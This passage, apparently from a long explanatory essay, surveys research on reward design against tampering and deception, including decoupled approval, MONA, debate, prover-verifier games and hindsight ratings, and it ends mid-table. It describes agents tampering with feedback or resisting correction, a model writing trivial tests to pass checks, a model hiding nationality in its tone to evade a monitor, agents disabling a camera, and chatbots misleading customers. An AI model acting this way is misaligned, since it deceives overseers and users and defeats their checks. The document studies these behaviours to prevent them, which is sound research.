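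The designer knows the person's ratings and has a model of her beliefs, so the designer can use the second equation to infer what she values. Putting those values into the first equation gives the worth of what actually happened.

Suppose the manager gives 5 points to a repair without a leak and 1 point to a repair with a leak she can see. She also gives 5 points to a third repair, which has a leak behind a panel she never opens. An ordinary reward model with access to all the site's data averages the ratings of the two leaky repairs and assigns a leaky repair 3 points, so a leak lowers the score by only 2. A designer who knows she missed the second leak treats that rating as one for a repair without a leak. A leak then lowers the score by 4, and the third repair is worth 1 point.

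### When this works

As with repairs that always look the same to her, the method fails if she never notices a leak. In Lang and Forré's example, an evaluator rates four samples of computer code and misses a security flaw in one of them. Her ratings are compatible with any view about security flaws, even that they are desirable. If she also rates a fifth sample and notices a flaw in it, the designer can work out all her values correctly, although she is still wrong about the earlier sample.

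In general, the ratings are enough if the true features of every possible episode are a weighted sum of feature lists that she has believed at some point:

$$\lambda(\xi) \in \text{span}\{\varepsilon(o) : o \in O\} \quad\text{for every } \xi,$$

where $O$ is the set of things she has rated. She doesn't have to judge every episode correctly, but she has to notice each kind of problem some of the time. Knowing something about her values in advance can make up for missing ratings. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a designer needs ratings of four stories to work out what a child likes, but only three after learning that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons, and the other way round.

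The designer also has to know what the person believes, which is difficult. Lang and Forré prove that a more general model is enough if it can express every combination of values and ratings that the correct one can. But a more general model may leave more possibilities open, and ruling them out may require more varied ratings.

They suggest building such a model from a capable language model. The designer would give the language model only what the manager saw and fit a simple linear formula that predicts her ratings from the model's internal activity. The designer would then give it the full record of the repair and apply the same formula. In the simplest case, the only difference from ordinary training on human feedback is that the reward model is given nothing hidden from the person while it learns from her ratings.

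That covers leaks she couldn't see, but not evidence she saw but misunderstood. To cover that too, the language model would have to make the same mistake. Lang and Forré propose telling it to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version. They consider this the most speculative part of the proposal. A model told to imitate a person may change what it writes while its internal activity, which the formula uses, still reflects its own knowledge.

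The paper is theoretical, so none of this has experimental support yet. Lang and Forré suggest starting experiments with simulated people whose beliefs the researcher knows exactly. It is also uncertain whether people's values add up feature by feature, as the equations assume. It is unclear how well the method works with comparisons between answers, where one of its guarantees no longer holds. Training an agent on the estimated values would bring back the problem of overrated drafts, because training would favor episodes where the estimate is too high.

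A good model of the manager's beliefs would also predict which leaks she will miss. An agent trained to maximise her rating, $G_O$, could use the model to leave leaks where she won't notice them, so the designer has to make sure the reward is the estimate of $G$.

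## Can training remove the incentive to win approval by influencing the person?

A designer can arrange the agent's rewards so that it gains nothing by influencing the manager, even if it is still able to. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this. They draw the agent's situation as a graph to work out which rewards have that effect.

### Nodes and arrows

A causal influence diagram has squares for the agent's decisions, circles for other events and facts, and a third shape for rewards. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision marks information that the agent has when it decides.

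Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, use the example of a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat. In their diagram, an arrow runs from the recommendation to the reward, which is the person's fitness. Physical activity also affects fitness, but the program can't observe it, so it relies on a step count. If the program also receives an estimate of walking distance that comes from the step count alone, the estimate adds no information, so they delete its arrow to the decision. They prove that, in a diagram with one decision, control over an event can be valuable to the agent only if a path of arrows still leads from that event to a reward. The distance estimate no longer has such a path, but the step count does, and controlling it could be valuable because a more accurate count would improve the recommendation.

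The agent also needs to be able to affect the event, so the path has to start at one of its decisions. Suppose the site manager scores each week's work at the water company. Two such paths lead to the maintenance agent's score:

$$\text{action} \to \text{pump} \to \text{score} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{action} \to \text{manager's judgement} \to \text{score}.$$

The company wants the agent to earn its score by fixing the pump. The path through the manager's judgement shows that the agent might also earn it by changing how she judges. But a diagram can only rule incentives out, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible. This manager may be too stubborn for the agent to sway.

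### Feedback tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* defines tampering with a reward function as changing it by breaking a condition the designer relied on. In feedback tampering, the agent interferes with the feedback people use to train or correct the reward function.

The paper's example is a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds, but the software starts out rewarding rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the reward setting. The agent can also change the reward settings itself by stepping on certain tiles. It scores highest by making rocks and diamonds both worth a point and collecting everything.

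The arrows alone don't show which influence counts as tampering, because true and false explanations affect the manager's judgement through the same path. The designer's condition distinguishes them, for example by requiring that the manager judge from accurate information. Cutting the path altogether would also stop the agent from informing her.

One remedy in the paper is to have the agent evaluate future results with its current reward function. An agent that judged next month's repairs by the manager's present standards would gain nothing by getting the manager to lower them. But an agent that foresees a change to its reward function may try to prevent it. In the grid, such an agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. A version that plans as if its reward function will never change accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

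The proof that this version has no reason to tamper assumes that the reward function doesn't directly affect the world. That assumption fails at the water company, because the manager's judgement also decides whether a crew goes in. Even with a fixed reward function, the agent would have a reason to persuade her, since her approval gets the repair done.

### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

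*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) separates the action the agent takes from the action a supervisor judges. The supervisor's approval takes into account an action's long-term consequences, so the agent only has to maximise approval at the current step.

At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out $a$ and asks the supervisor about $k$. If $\delta(s,k)$ is her uninfluenced approval of $k$ in situation $s$, and $a$ leads to situation $s'$, the agent receives

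$$\tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'},$$

where $c_{s'}$ is whatever the new situation adds to her score. Training then changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \tilde d\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. This is the same kind of update that Cursor uses for its Tab assistant, except that the score makes $k$ more or less likely, not $a$.

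Suppose the manager would give a pump inspection 6 points and a cheerful newsletter about maintenance 2. The newsletter puts her in a good mood, which adds 5 points to whatever she scores next. If she scores each action after the agent takes it, the newsletter gets 7 points and beats the inspection.

Suppose the agent sends the newsletter half the time under decoupled approval. When asked about the inspection, she gives it 6 or 11 points, an average of 8.5. When asked about the newsletter, she gives it 2 or 7, an average of 4.5. The inspection is still 4 points ahead, as it would be if her mood never changed.

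The general proof follows the same reasoning. Because the agent draws $a$ and $k$ independently, the average effect of the influence on the update is

$$\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] = 0.$$

The second factor is zero because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so they can't all rise together. Her changing mood can make individual updates noisier, but it doesn't push the policy towards sending newsletters.

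This works only if the influence adds the same amount to every answer, whichever action the question is about. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. Some restriction is unavoidable, because if an action could turn every answer into a 10, the answers would contain no information. The proof also takes the supervisor's uninfluenced approval as the correct target, so it doesn't cover cases where her own judgment is wrong.

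### A score stored in two blocks

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a platform for studying agents that can corrupt their own feedback. In this simulated 3D world, the distance between two blocks represents the feedback, and the agent can push or throw the blocks.

The agent's task was to collect small apples worth 1 point each and then a large one worth 10, which ended the episode. A network trained on the true rewards, not a person, gave the approval, which included no penalty for tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback was ever off by more than 10.

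| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

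The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is a rough estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate.

Agents that maximised approval one step at a time, without decoupling, already showed most of the improvement over ordinary training. They didn't seek out the blocks, but they used any they came across on the way to the apples. Decoupling reduced this opportunistic tampering by more than half.

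The detector fired in 98% of the episodes of an ordinary agent it had not seen before, but it did badly on an agent trained with its penalty. That agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

### Approval for one step at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning lets later rewards flow back to earlier actions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that flow. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent chooses its action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ to maximise only

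$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer must make this estimate without observing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only if the overseer sees the value of each step.

Suppose the maintenance agent could disconnect the alarm that sounds after a failed repair. The manager would give this week's work 6 points if the agent left the alarm alone, and 5 if it spent time disconnecting it. Next week, she would give its repairs an average of 6 points with a working alarm and 9 without one. Over two weeks, disconnecting the alarm earns 14 points and leaving it alone earns 12, so ordinary training favours disconnecting it. MONA counts only this week's points, 5 against 6, so the agent leaves the alarm alone.

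In the causal diagram, no path leads from later events to the current reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent therefore has no incentive to control later situations or rewards. It still has an incentive to control the current situation and the approval it receives for its current action.

### Two tests with language models

Farquhar and colleagues ran two experiments with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. Each task had two steps, and the ordinary and MONA versions received the same reward at each step. Only ordinary training also counted the second step's reward toward the first step.

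In the programming task, the model wrote ten tests for a problem and then a program to pass them. A model judge checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. For a sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. The ordinarily trained model scored higher than the MONA model during training but did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

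The starting point was artificial because the researchers told the model it was a bad programmer. Without that instruction, the model was already too good at the task to improve much.

In the other task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone. In the invented data, every Welsh applicant deserved a loan and no English applicant did, while income and expenses indicated the right decision only 70% of the time. A right decision scored 1 point and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

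Ordinary training took the model above that limit, and a monitor that looked for references to nationality almost never penalized it. The model had learned to describe the same finances more doubtfully if the applicant was English, and to read that tone when it made the decision. Changing only the nationality in an application sharply reduced the model's performance. The MONA version reached about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

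This result matters for faithful explanations because the ordinary model's summary gave a person's finances as the reason for doubt, when the person's nationality had shaped the tone. MONA removed the incentive to write that misleading summary because the summary led to reward only at the next step.

### What the short horizon costs

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the overseer's foresight is perfect. If the approval correctly values how an expert would continue, MONA does at least as well as the expert. But the agent can't learn a good step if a real overseer doesn't see its value. Their example is a move the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players found baffling and only later recognised as brilliant. Similarly, a maintenance agent that found an odd but effective way to run a pump couldn't learn to use it if its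 manager saw no point in it.

In the programming task, the model trained with MONA scored lower in training but did better work. In the loan task, it missed out on points that the researchers didn't want it to earn. Both tasks favoured MONA because the researchers had built flaws into the rewards. Where the final reward is accurate, a shorter horizon could reduce real performance. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended more monitoring first.

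The overseer's foresight doesn't have to be perfect. In a grid world called Camera Dropbox, the agent should push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the episode. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera and push in both boxes. Agents trained with MONA didn't do this, and they could still do the task with quite noisy approval if the researchers let them look a few steps ahead. When they looked too far ahead, they again learned to block the camera.

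*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the data released with the original work. In 91.5% of cases, the ordinary agent blocked the camera and scored twice, while the MONA agent never did. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with a small model trained to predict it. The best agent still never used the trick, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original MONA agent.

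Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, while the original runs lasted about a million, so the result doesn't yet show that learned approval is safe or that it hurts task performance. An agent that usually fails at the task may also fail to discover the trick.

### A false explanation needs only one step

Suppose the maintenance agent submits a plan for approval that it has rated as bad. In the earlier example, the manager accepts 20% of bad plans when the explanation is checkable and 90% when it is polished. The polished explanation raises the chance of acceptance immediately, through its own content, and neither method removes that advantage.

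With decoupled approval, the agent can ask the manager about a plan it isn't carrying out. But she has to read the explanation to answer, so the explanation still persuades her. A newsletter that puts her in a generous mood may raise her approval of both versions equally, but the polished version stays 70 percentage points ahead.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption fails for "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the score specifically for questions about those actions. They don't discuss explanations, but a persuasive explanation has much the same effect. It also makes the manager's approval inaccurate, which violates the other assumption.

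Short-horizon approval still gives the agent a reason to prefer an action with a 90% chance of immediate acceptance over one with a 20% chance. Farquhar and colleagues say that the agent can still gain by making a rater think an action will turn out well, and that MONA can't cure sycophancy. They also warn that letting the agent explain its action before the overseer scores it can make this kind of reward hacking more likely.

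| What the agent does | Rewarded under decoupled approval? | Rewarded under short-horizon approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a newsletter that raises every score she gives next | No | Yes, if she scores it afterwards |
| Disconnects the alarm to get better scores next week | No | No |
| Supports a bad plan with a false but convincing explanation | Yes | Yes |

A short horizon could even make lying more attractive. Suppose the manager will discover the lie next week, and the agent will lose one acceptance because she trusts it less. An agent that counts both weeks expects 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 from the lie and 0.2 from the checkable explanation, so it does better by being honest. An agent that counts only this week compares 0.9 with 0.2 and lies. The manager could in principle lower her approval score to account for the future loss of trust, but she has no reason to do so while she believes the lie.

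In Wen and colleagues' reading task, each argument received a single score, so there was no later reward for MONA to remove.

The designer could hide the agent's explanation from the person who approves the plan and let her judge the plan from the sensor data alone. The agent would then gain nothing by polishing its explanation. But she would miss whatever the agent could have told her about the pump, and the agent would get no training in how to explain.

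### Scoring the results instead

If the manager scored the plan only after the crew had opened the pump, the crew's findings would expose many false explanations, so a convincing but false story about a healthy bearing would earn little. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a related remedy for sycophancy, proposed by Liang and colleagues, in which overseers see a simulated outcome before they rate an answer.

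This conflicts with MONA's rule that approval mustn't depend on actual consequences. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried scoring each summary by the decision a frozen copy of the model made from it. The model being trained soon learned to hide nationality in the tone again, because the frozen copy responded to that tone. The model being trained no longer had to coordinate with its own later decisions, but it could still influence the frozen copy's decisions.

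Handing the prediction to better-informed people carries a similar risk. If traders in a prediction market noticed the hidden signal, they might correctly predict a high score without explaining why. The overseer would then approve the summary and reward a trick she had not seen.

Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep approval separate from outcomes and to address single-step deception in other ways, such as helping the overseer check the agent's work. Their experiment supports that caution where the agent can influence the evidence about results. If a crew inspects the bearing independently, its findings seem a better basis for the score than the manager's first impression. But if the agent tells the crew where to look or writes up the inspection, the reported results could mislead her, as the agent's other explanations could.

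### Can a designer know the diagram?

The designer does know some of the arrows, because they describe the training software. For example, the way the designer wrote the update determines whether next week's score can change the probability of this week's action. MONA's guarantee depends largely on arrows like these.

The arrows that run through the manager are much less certain. Inspecting the software doesn't reveal whether a newsletter raises all her scores equally or mostly helps proposals that resemble it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that its assumptions may not fully hold in many settings, but says that a diagram at least makes them explicit, so a designer can judge each one. The diagram can help the designer find a missing safeguard, but it doesn't establish that the safeguard works on a particular person.

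The learning algorithm matters too. Uesato and colleagues' Q-learning version needs a correction for how often the agent asks about each action. Without it, the method can converge on tampering, even though the supervisor's feedback is the same. In the apple task, leaving out the correction raised tampering from 12% to 19%. A diagram also may not show the step size the designer chose. If the designer counts the maintenance agent's month-long investigation as one step, MONA does not prevent tricks within that month.

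Even a correct diagram describes only what training rewards. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model may pursue reward hacks because of a "character" it acquired elsewhere. In the loan experiment, the researchers once accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the model earned points for mentioning nationality. With ordinary training, it still left nationality out of the text and hid it in the tone, probably because it already tended not to mention nationality. A maintenance agent built on a model that already writes confident explanations could likewise keep writing them after training stopped rewarding them.

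## Can the person's judgement be made harder to satisfy with a false explanation?

Under decoupled and short-horizon approval, an agent can still gain reward by giving a polished explanation of a bad plan, because the site manager accepts 90% of such plans and her answer affects the reward. A designer can instead keep her answer in the reward and try to make that answer depend more on whether the plan is good.

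She accepts 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones when the explanations are checkable, and 95% of good plans and 90% of bad ones when they are polished. The designer wants her to accept fewer of the bad plans that come with polished explanations, while still accepting nearly as many of the good ones. If 60% of plans are good, the company gains 0.08 points per proposal for each ten-percentage-point fall in her acceptance of bad plans, and 0.06 for each ten-percentage-point rise in her acceptance of good plans. If she accepted 95% of good plans and 20% of bad ones, the company would earn 0.41 points per proposal, compared with 0.32 from checkable explanations.

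### Giving the agent an opponent

Sukovic and Radanovic (2024), in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, train an agent partly on whether its decisions survive a debate. A baseline policy, trained only on the task, chooses an action $a_t^B$, and the agent chooses $a_t$. Two other programs then take turns revealing facts about the situation, one in support of each action. A judge sees only those facts and scores both actions. The debate reward $r^d$ is 5 if the agent's action gets the higher score, −5 if it gets the lower one, and 0 for a tie. The agent maximises the expected value of

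$$\sum_t \gamma^t \big[(1-\lambda)\, r^e(s_t, a_t) + \lambda\, r^d(s_t, a_t, a_t^B)\big],$$

where $r^e$ is the ordinary task reward and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the debate.

Suppose realigning a pump's shaft is worth 8 points to the water company and replacing the bearing is worth 6. The baseline policy chooses realignment, but the case for it is hard to follow, and replacement wins the debate. With $\lambda = 0.25$, realignment scores 0.75 × 8 = 6 and replacement scores 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 5 = 5.75, so the agent still chooses realignment. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the scores are 4 and 5.5, so the agent switches to replacement, which is easier to defend but worth 2 points less to the company.

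Sukovic and Radanovic tested the method on the records of 18,585 hospital patients with sepsis, a severe infection that damages organs. For every four-hour period, the agent chose one of 25 dose combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. It gained 15 points if the patient survived and lost 15 if the patient died, with smaller rewards along the way for signs of organ health. The debaters could reveal six of the 44 facts recorded about a patient, such as heart rate or temperature.

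The judge was a neural network trained on the assumption that a human judge would always prefer the clinician's actual treatment to a random alternative. When it saw six random facts, it picked the clinician's treatment 65% of the time. When a program arguing for that treatment chose the facts, the figure rose to almost 90%. This shows that the program could find persuasive facts, but not that debate finds the right answer, because the program was already arguing for the right answer.

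A harder test added a "confuser", a program that had learned to win the judge over to the other treatment. Each side revealed three facts. Against a program that had learned to argue without an opponent, the confuser lowered the judge's accuracy to 38%, so the wrong treatment won 62% of the time. Against programs trained through debate, accuracy stayed at about 85%, so the wrong treatment won about 15% of the time. The equivalent rate for the manager is the 90% of bad plans she accepts, which debate should lower. The confuser used only true facts, so limiting an agent to true statements, or to a fixed menu as in Ardent, isn't enough to protect a judge.

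Sukovic and Radanovic say their method produced decisions the judge strongly favoured "while hardly sacrificing any performance". They also report an inherent trade-off between performance and justifiability, which they show as curves rather than a single figure. Even an agent trained on debate alone ($\lambda = 1$) remained competitive. But the judge preferred whatever clinicians had done, so the debate reward steered the agent towards treatments that doctors had already chosen. If the judge had shared a common misconception about sepsis, the reward would have steered the agent towards that. The researchers estimated performance from old records, without treating anyone.

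### Debate in front of people

Up to 2024, the evidence on debate with human judges was mixed. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) summarises several of the experiments. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debate didn't make people more accurate when they had little time. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that people judged better after a debate than after hearing a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debaters trained only to persuade could help non-expert judges, both people and language models.

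The last result is encouraging for learning from acceptance. In Wen and colleagues' study, training for approval made the models more misleading, but the reader heard only one side.

Most of these experiments used questions about a fictional story, and the arguments consisted mainly of verified quotations. The debaters' advantage was having information that the judge lacked, which they could share by quoting it. The manager may have all the sensor readings but lack the engineering knowledge to interpret them, and it is less clear that a second advocate would help her do so.

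### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Kirchner and colleagues train a strong language model, the prover, to write solutions that a much weaker one, the verifier, can check. Both belong to the GPT-4 family, but the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. The problems are grade-school mathematics with known answers.

Training alternates between the two models. The verifier first learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Then the prover learns to play two roles, depending on its instructions. It earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly in the "helpful" role, and for incorrect ones that the verifier scores highly in the "sneaky" role. The next verifier also trains on the sneaky solutions, so a trick that worked in one round tends to fail in the next.

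The ideal result has two properties. If $h(x)$ is the helpful prover's solution to problem $x$ and $v$ is the verifier's score from 0 to 1, then

- completeness means that $h(x)$ is correct and $v(x, h(x)) = 1$ for every problem;
- soundness means that $v(x, z) = 0$ for every incorrect solution $z$ that any prover of the same kind could write.

For the manager, completeness would mean accepting 100% of good plans, and soundness would mean accepting 0% of bad ones, even if the agent were trying to fool her. The helpful role should therefore keep her acceptance of good plans from falling below 95%, while the sneaky role should reduce her acceptance of bad plans from 90%, although real models only approximate this.

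The sneaky solutions became subtler over the rounds. An early one rambled about why someone might sell lemonade. In a later one, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, with paint at $50 a gallon and 400 square feet to the gallon. They need three gallons, so each should pay $75. The solution's only error is in dividing 1,150 by 400, where it gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. It then rounds up to four gallons and charges each flatmate $100.

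The version of the reward that worked best took a point from any solution with a below-average verifier score, whether or not the solution was correct. Another version counted the verifier's score only if the solution's correctness matched the assigned role. It worked less well, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect this was because the two roles drifted into different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style instead of the errors.

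They also tried rewarding the prover for the verifier's score alone, which is equivalent to rewarding the maintenance agent for acceptance alone. In each round, they trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct. Retraining the verifier on the results generally delayed this drop in accuracy but didn't prevent it for every size of verifier.

### What happened when people checked the solutions

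In the main human test, 75 people had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. The researchers gave everyone a balance of correct and incorrect solutions, left out four people who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgements.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that training the prover only for correct answers made its solutions much harder to judge. People made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as they did judging less optimised ones. The prover began to solve each problem in several ways, and its writing eventually became largely unintelligible, although its answers were still right.

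Over successive rounds of prover-verifier training, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, they judged them about as well as the original model's solutions, and the prover solved more problems than that model. So the method kept solutions from becoming harder to judge, but it didn't make them easier to judge than they had been at the start. It also raised the number of correct answers by only about half as much as training on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax.

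The test provides less evidence about deliberate deception. In an earlier pilot, ten people judged sneaky solutions, and their accuracy fell in later rounds. The researchers say the pilot may be flawed because everyone saw the rounds in the same order over a month and may have learned or become tired. If the result is real, the method has a serious side effect. The sneaky role could get more bad plans past the manager even as the verifier accepts fewer, because only the verifier is trained again in each round.

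The verifier's size also matters. Training became unstable and produced nonsense when the verifier was about a ten-thousandth the size of the prover, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool. The designer also needs known answers to train on. The water company could use crews' findings from past repairs, but only for faults the crews had identified correctly.

### Separating the answer from the proof

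In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) try to avoid the tax by splitting the work between two models, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. The solver is trained only to get the right answer. The translator rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky version of the translator is trained to make wrong answers convincing.

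On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for Kim and Lee's own version of the ordinary game. That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the model in the ordinary game had no space to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low accuracy. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

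The solver was also wrong on 43% of the problems, and the translator had to argue for the solver's answer anyway. Kim and Lee note that in these cases the honest translator, like the sneaky one, has to persuade the verifier to accept a wrong answer. The translator can't refuse to defend a bad plan, so the only protection is the verifier's ability to catch the error.

### Asking after the outcome is known

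When the manager approves a plan, she relies on a prediction of what it will do, which the agent's explanation can influence. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), propose asking people for their ratings after they have seen the consequences.

Let $z$ be the person's state of mind after talking to the agent, and $U(s, z)$ the benefit she can expect if the world is in state $s$ and she acts on what she now believes. Her rating on the spot and her rating in hindsight then correspond to

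$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[U(s, z)] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s, z)].$$

In the first case, $s$ comes from the person's own belief $b$, which the agent's explanation has shaped. In the second, it comes from a simulator $P$ that never receives the explanation. The simulator may be wrong about the world, but the agent can't bias it in its own favour by rewording the explanation.

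Liang and colleagues trained shopping chatbots using a language model that played the customer, simulated the outcome and gave the ratings. The chatbot knew the features of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. When the customer rated the chatbot immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the customer's real benefit fell. In one example, a chatbot trained this way claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, although neither did. A chatbot trained on hindsight ratings, which were given after the simulated outcome, said that none had it.

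They then tested two trained chatbots with 200 people. Each participant had to find a product that met a given requirement, and could ask about features and prices before deciding whether to buy. Participants rated the chatbot straight away. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and could return it. Everyone then rated the chatbot again.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
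|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The real benefit was −1 for a product that didn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. The first ratings were almost the same for both chatbots, so a company that asked for feedback at the end of the chat would have seen no reason to prefer either.

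The same reversal can happen with the manager. Suppose she rates an accepted plan 5 and a refused one 3, but lowers an accepted plan's rating to 1 if the crew later finds that the plan was bad. Her initial ratings average 4.12 for plans with checkable explanations and 4.86 for plans with polished ones. After the crew's findings, the averages are 3.80 and 3.42, so the plans with checkable explanations now rate higher.

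Hindsight mainly penalises accepting bad plans (the 90%) and does little about good plans that the manager refuses. In the shopping study, people who didn't buy learned nothing new before they gave their second rating. Similarly, if the manager refuses to replace a worn bearing, no crew opens the pump, and she may never find out that the plan was good. As with rewards for outcomes, an agent would still prefer polished explanations for plans it is confident in, here those it thinks have more than about an 82% chance of being good.

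The shopping task suited the method because one fact settled whether the purchase was a success. A repaired pump may run for months and then fail for reasons unrelated to the repair. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need more than a simple simulation. The result also depends on keeping the agent's words out of the simulator. If the simulator uses the agent's explanation to predict what happens to the pump, the agent can influence the outcome that the manager sees.

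### Scoring the decision

Another option is to measure whether an explanation improves the person's decisions, rather than whether the person approves of it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) develops a way to do this, and cites an analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI, which found that explanations didn't significantly improve those decisions.

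Their method starts from a specific task with a set of actions $a$, an unknown fact $s$ and a score $u(a, s)$. It compares two ideal decision-makers. One knows only how common each value of $s$ is, and the other also knows the data $x$ about the case and interprets them perfectly:

$$R_\varnothing = \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a, s)], \qquad R_X = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a, s) \mid x]\Big].$$

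The difference, $R_X - R_\varnothing$, is the most that anyone could gain from understanding the data, with or without an explanation. The behavioural value of an explanation is how much it changes the average score of real people.

A designer can score the manager's decisions this way, using the earlier values of 1 for a good plan carried out, −2 for a bad one and 0 for a refusal. Suppose that without an explanation she accepts 60% of good plans and 30% of bad ones, and that a perfect reader of the sensor data could tell exactly which plans are good.

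| Who decides | Average score | Change from no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who knows only that 60% of plans are good | 0 | |
| Manager without an explanation | 0.12 | |
| Manager with a checkable explanation | 0.32 | +0.20 |
| Manager with a polished explanation | −0.15 | −0.27 |
| Perfect reader of the data | 0.60 | |

The score in the second row, for example, is 0.6 × 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.12. The polished explanation is accepted most often but has a negative value. The checkable explanation closes a little under half of the gap between the manager's result alone and the best result possible with the data.

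In a medical example, Guo and colleagues score a biopsy 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and score doing no biopsy 0.5. Using hospital data, they estimate that a perfect reader would score about 0.12 higher than someone who treated every patient the same way, an improvement of roughly 25%. If that gain had been close to zero, testing explanations on this task would have been pointless, however good they were.

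They also prove that an explanation can't help a perfect reader who already has the data, because a program computed the explanation from those data and the model's prediction. Explanations help people who don't have all the data or can't interpret them fully, so the score depends on the audience. A note about vibration frequencies might help the manager a lot but not help the engineer who installed the sensor.

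The score combines the two acceptance rates, weighted by their consequences. This is sensible for the company, but it can hide blind acceptance when most plans are good, as most of the advice was in the used-car experiment. A designer who wants to know whether the manager can recognise bad plans should test her on equal numbers of good and bad ones, as Kirchner and colleagues did. In such a test, the checkable explanation scores 0.20 and the polished one −0.43.

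### Scoring predictions of the agent

The method can also test whether the manager understands the agent. Here the unknown fact $s$ is the agent's next choice, her action is a guess about that choice, and a correct guess earns 1 point. The score doesn't depend directly on either acceptance rate. It should help her to notice when a plan doesn't follow from the agent's usual reasons.

The agent cites vibration but replaces the bearings in that building every spring. The designer asks the manager to predict what the agent would do in four cases, with a vibrating pump and a silent pump in spring and the same two in autumn. She expects it to replace the bearings whenever a pump vibrates. The agent would replace both pumps' bearings in spring and neither's in autumn, so she is right about two of the four cases, no better than guessing. If the agent had told her that it replaces the bearings every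 spring, she could have predicted all four correctly, even though the season is a poor reason to open a silent pump.

The result depends heavily on the choice of test cases. If the designer used only last year's records, where the pumps happened to vibrate in spring, the false explanation would get a perfect score. Good predictions don't prove that an explanation gives the real reasons, just as they don't for a separate observer trained to model the agent. An agent rewarded for being predictable could also raise its score by choosing simpler repairs.

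### True for the wrong reason

The spring agent's explanation is true but unfaithful if the bearing really is worn. The agent that correctly cites its vibration reading when the sensor's mount is loose gives a faithful but false explanation. The methods treat these two explanations very differently.

| Method | True but unfaithful | Faithful but false |
|---|---|---|
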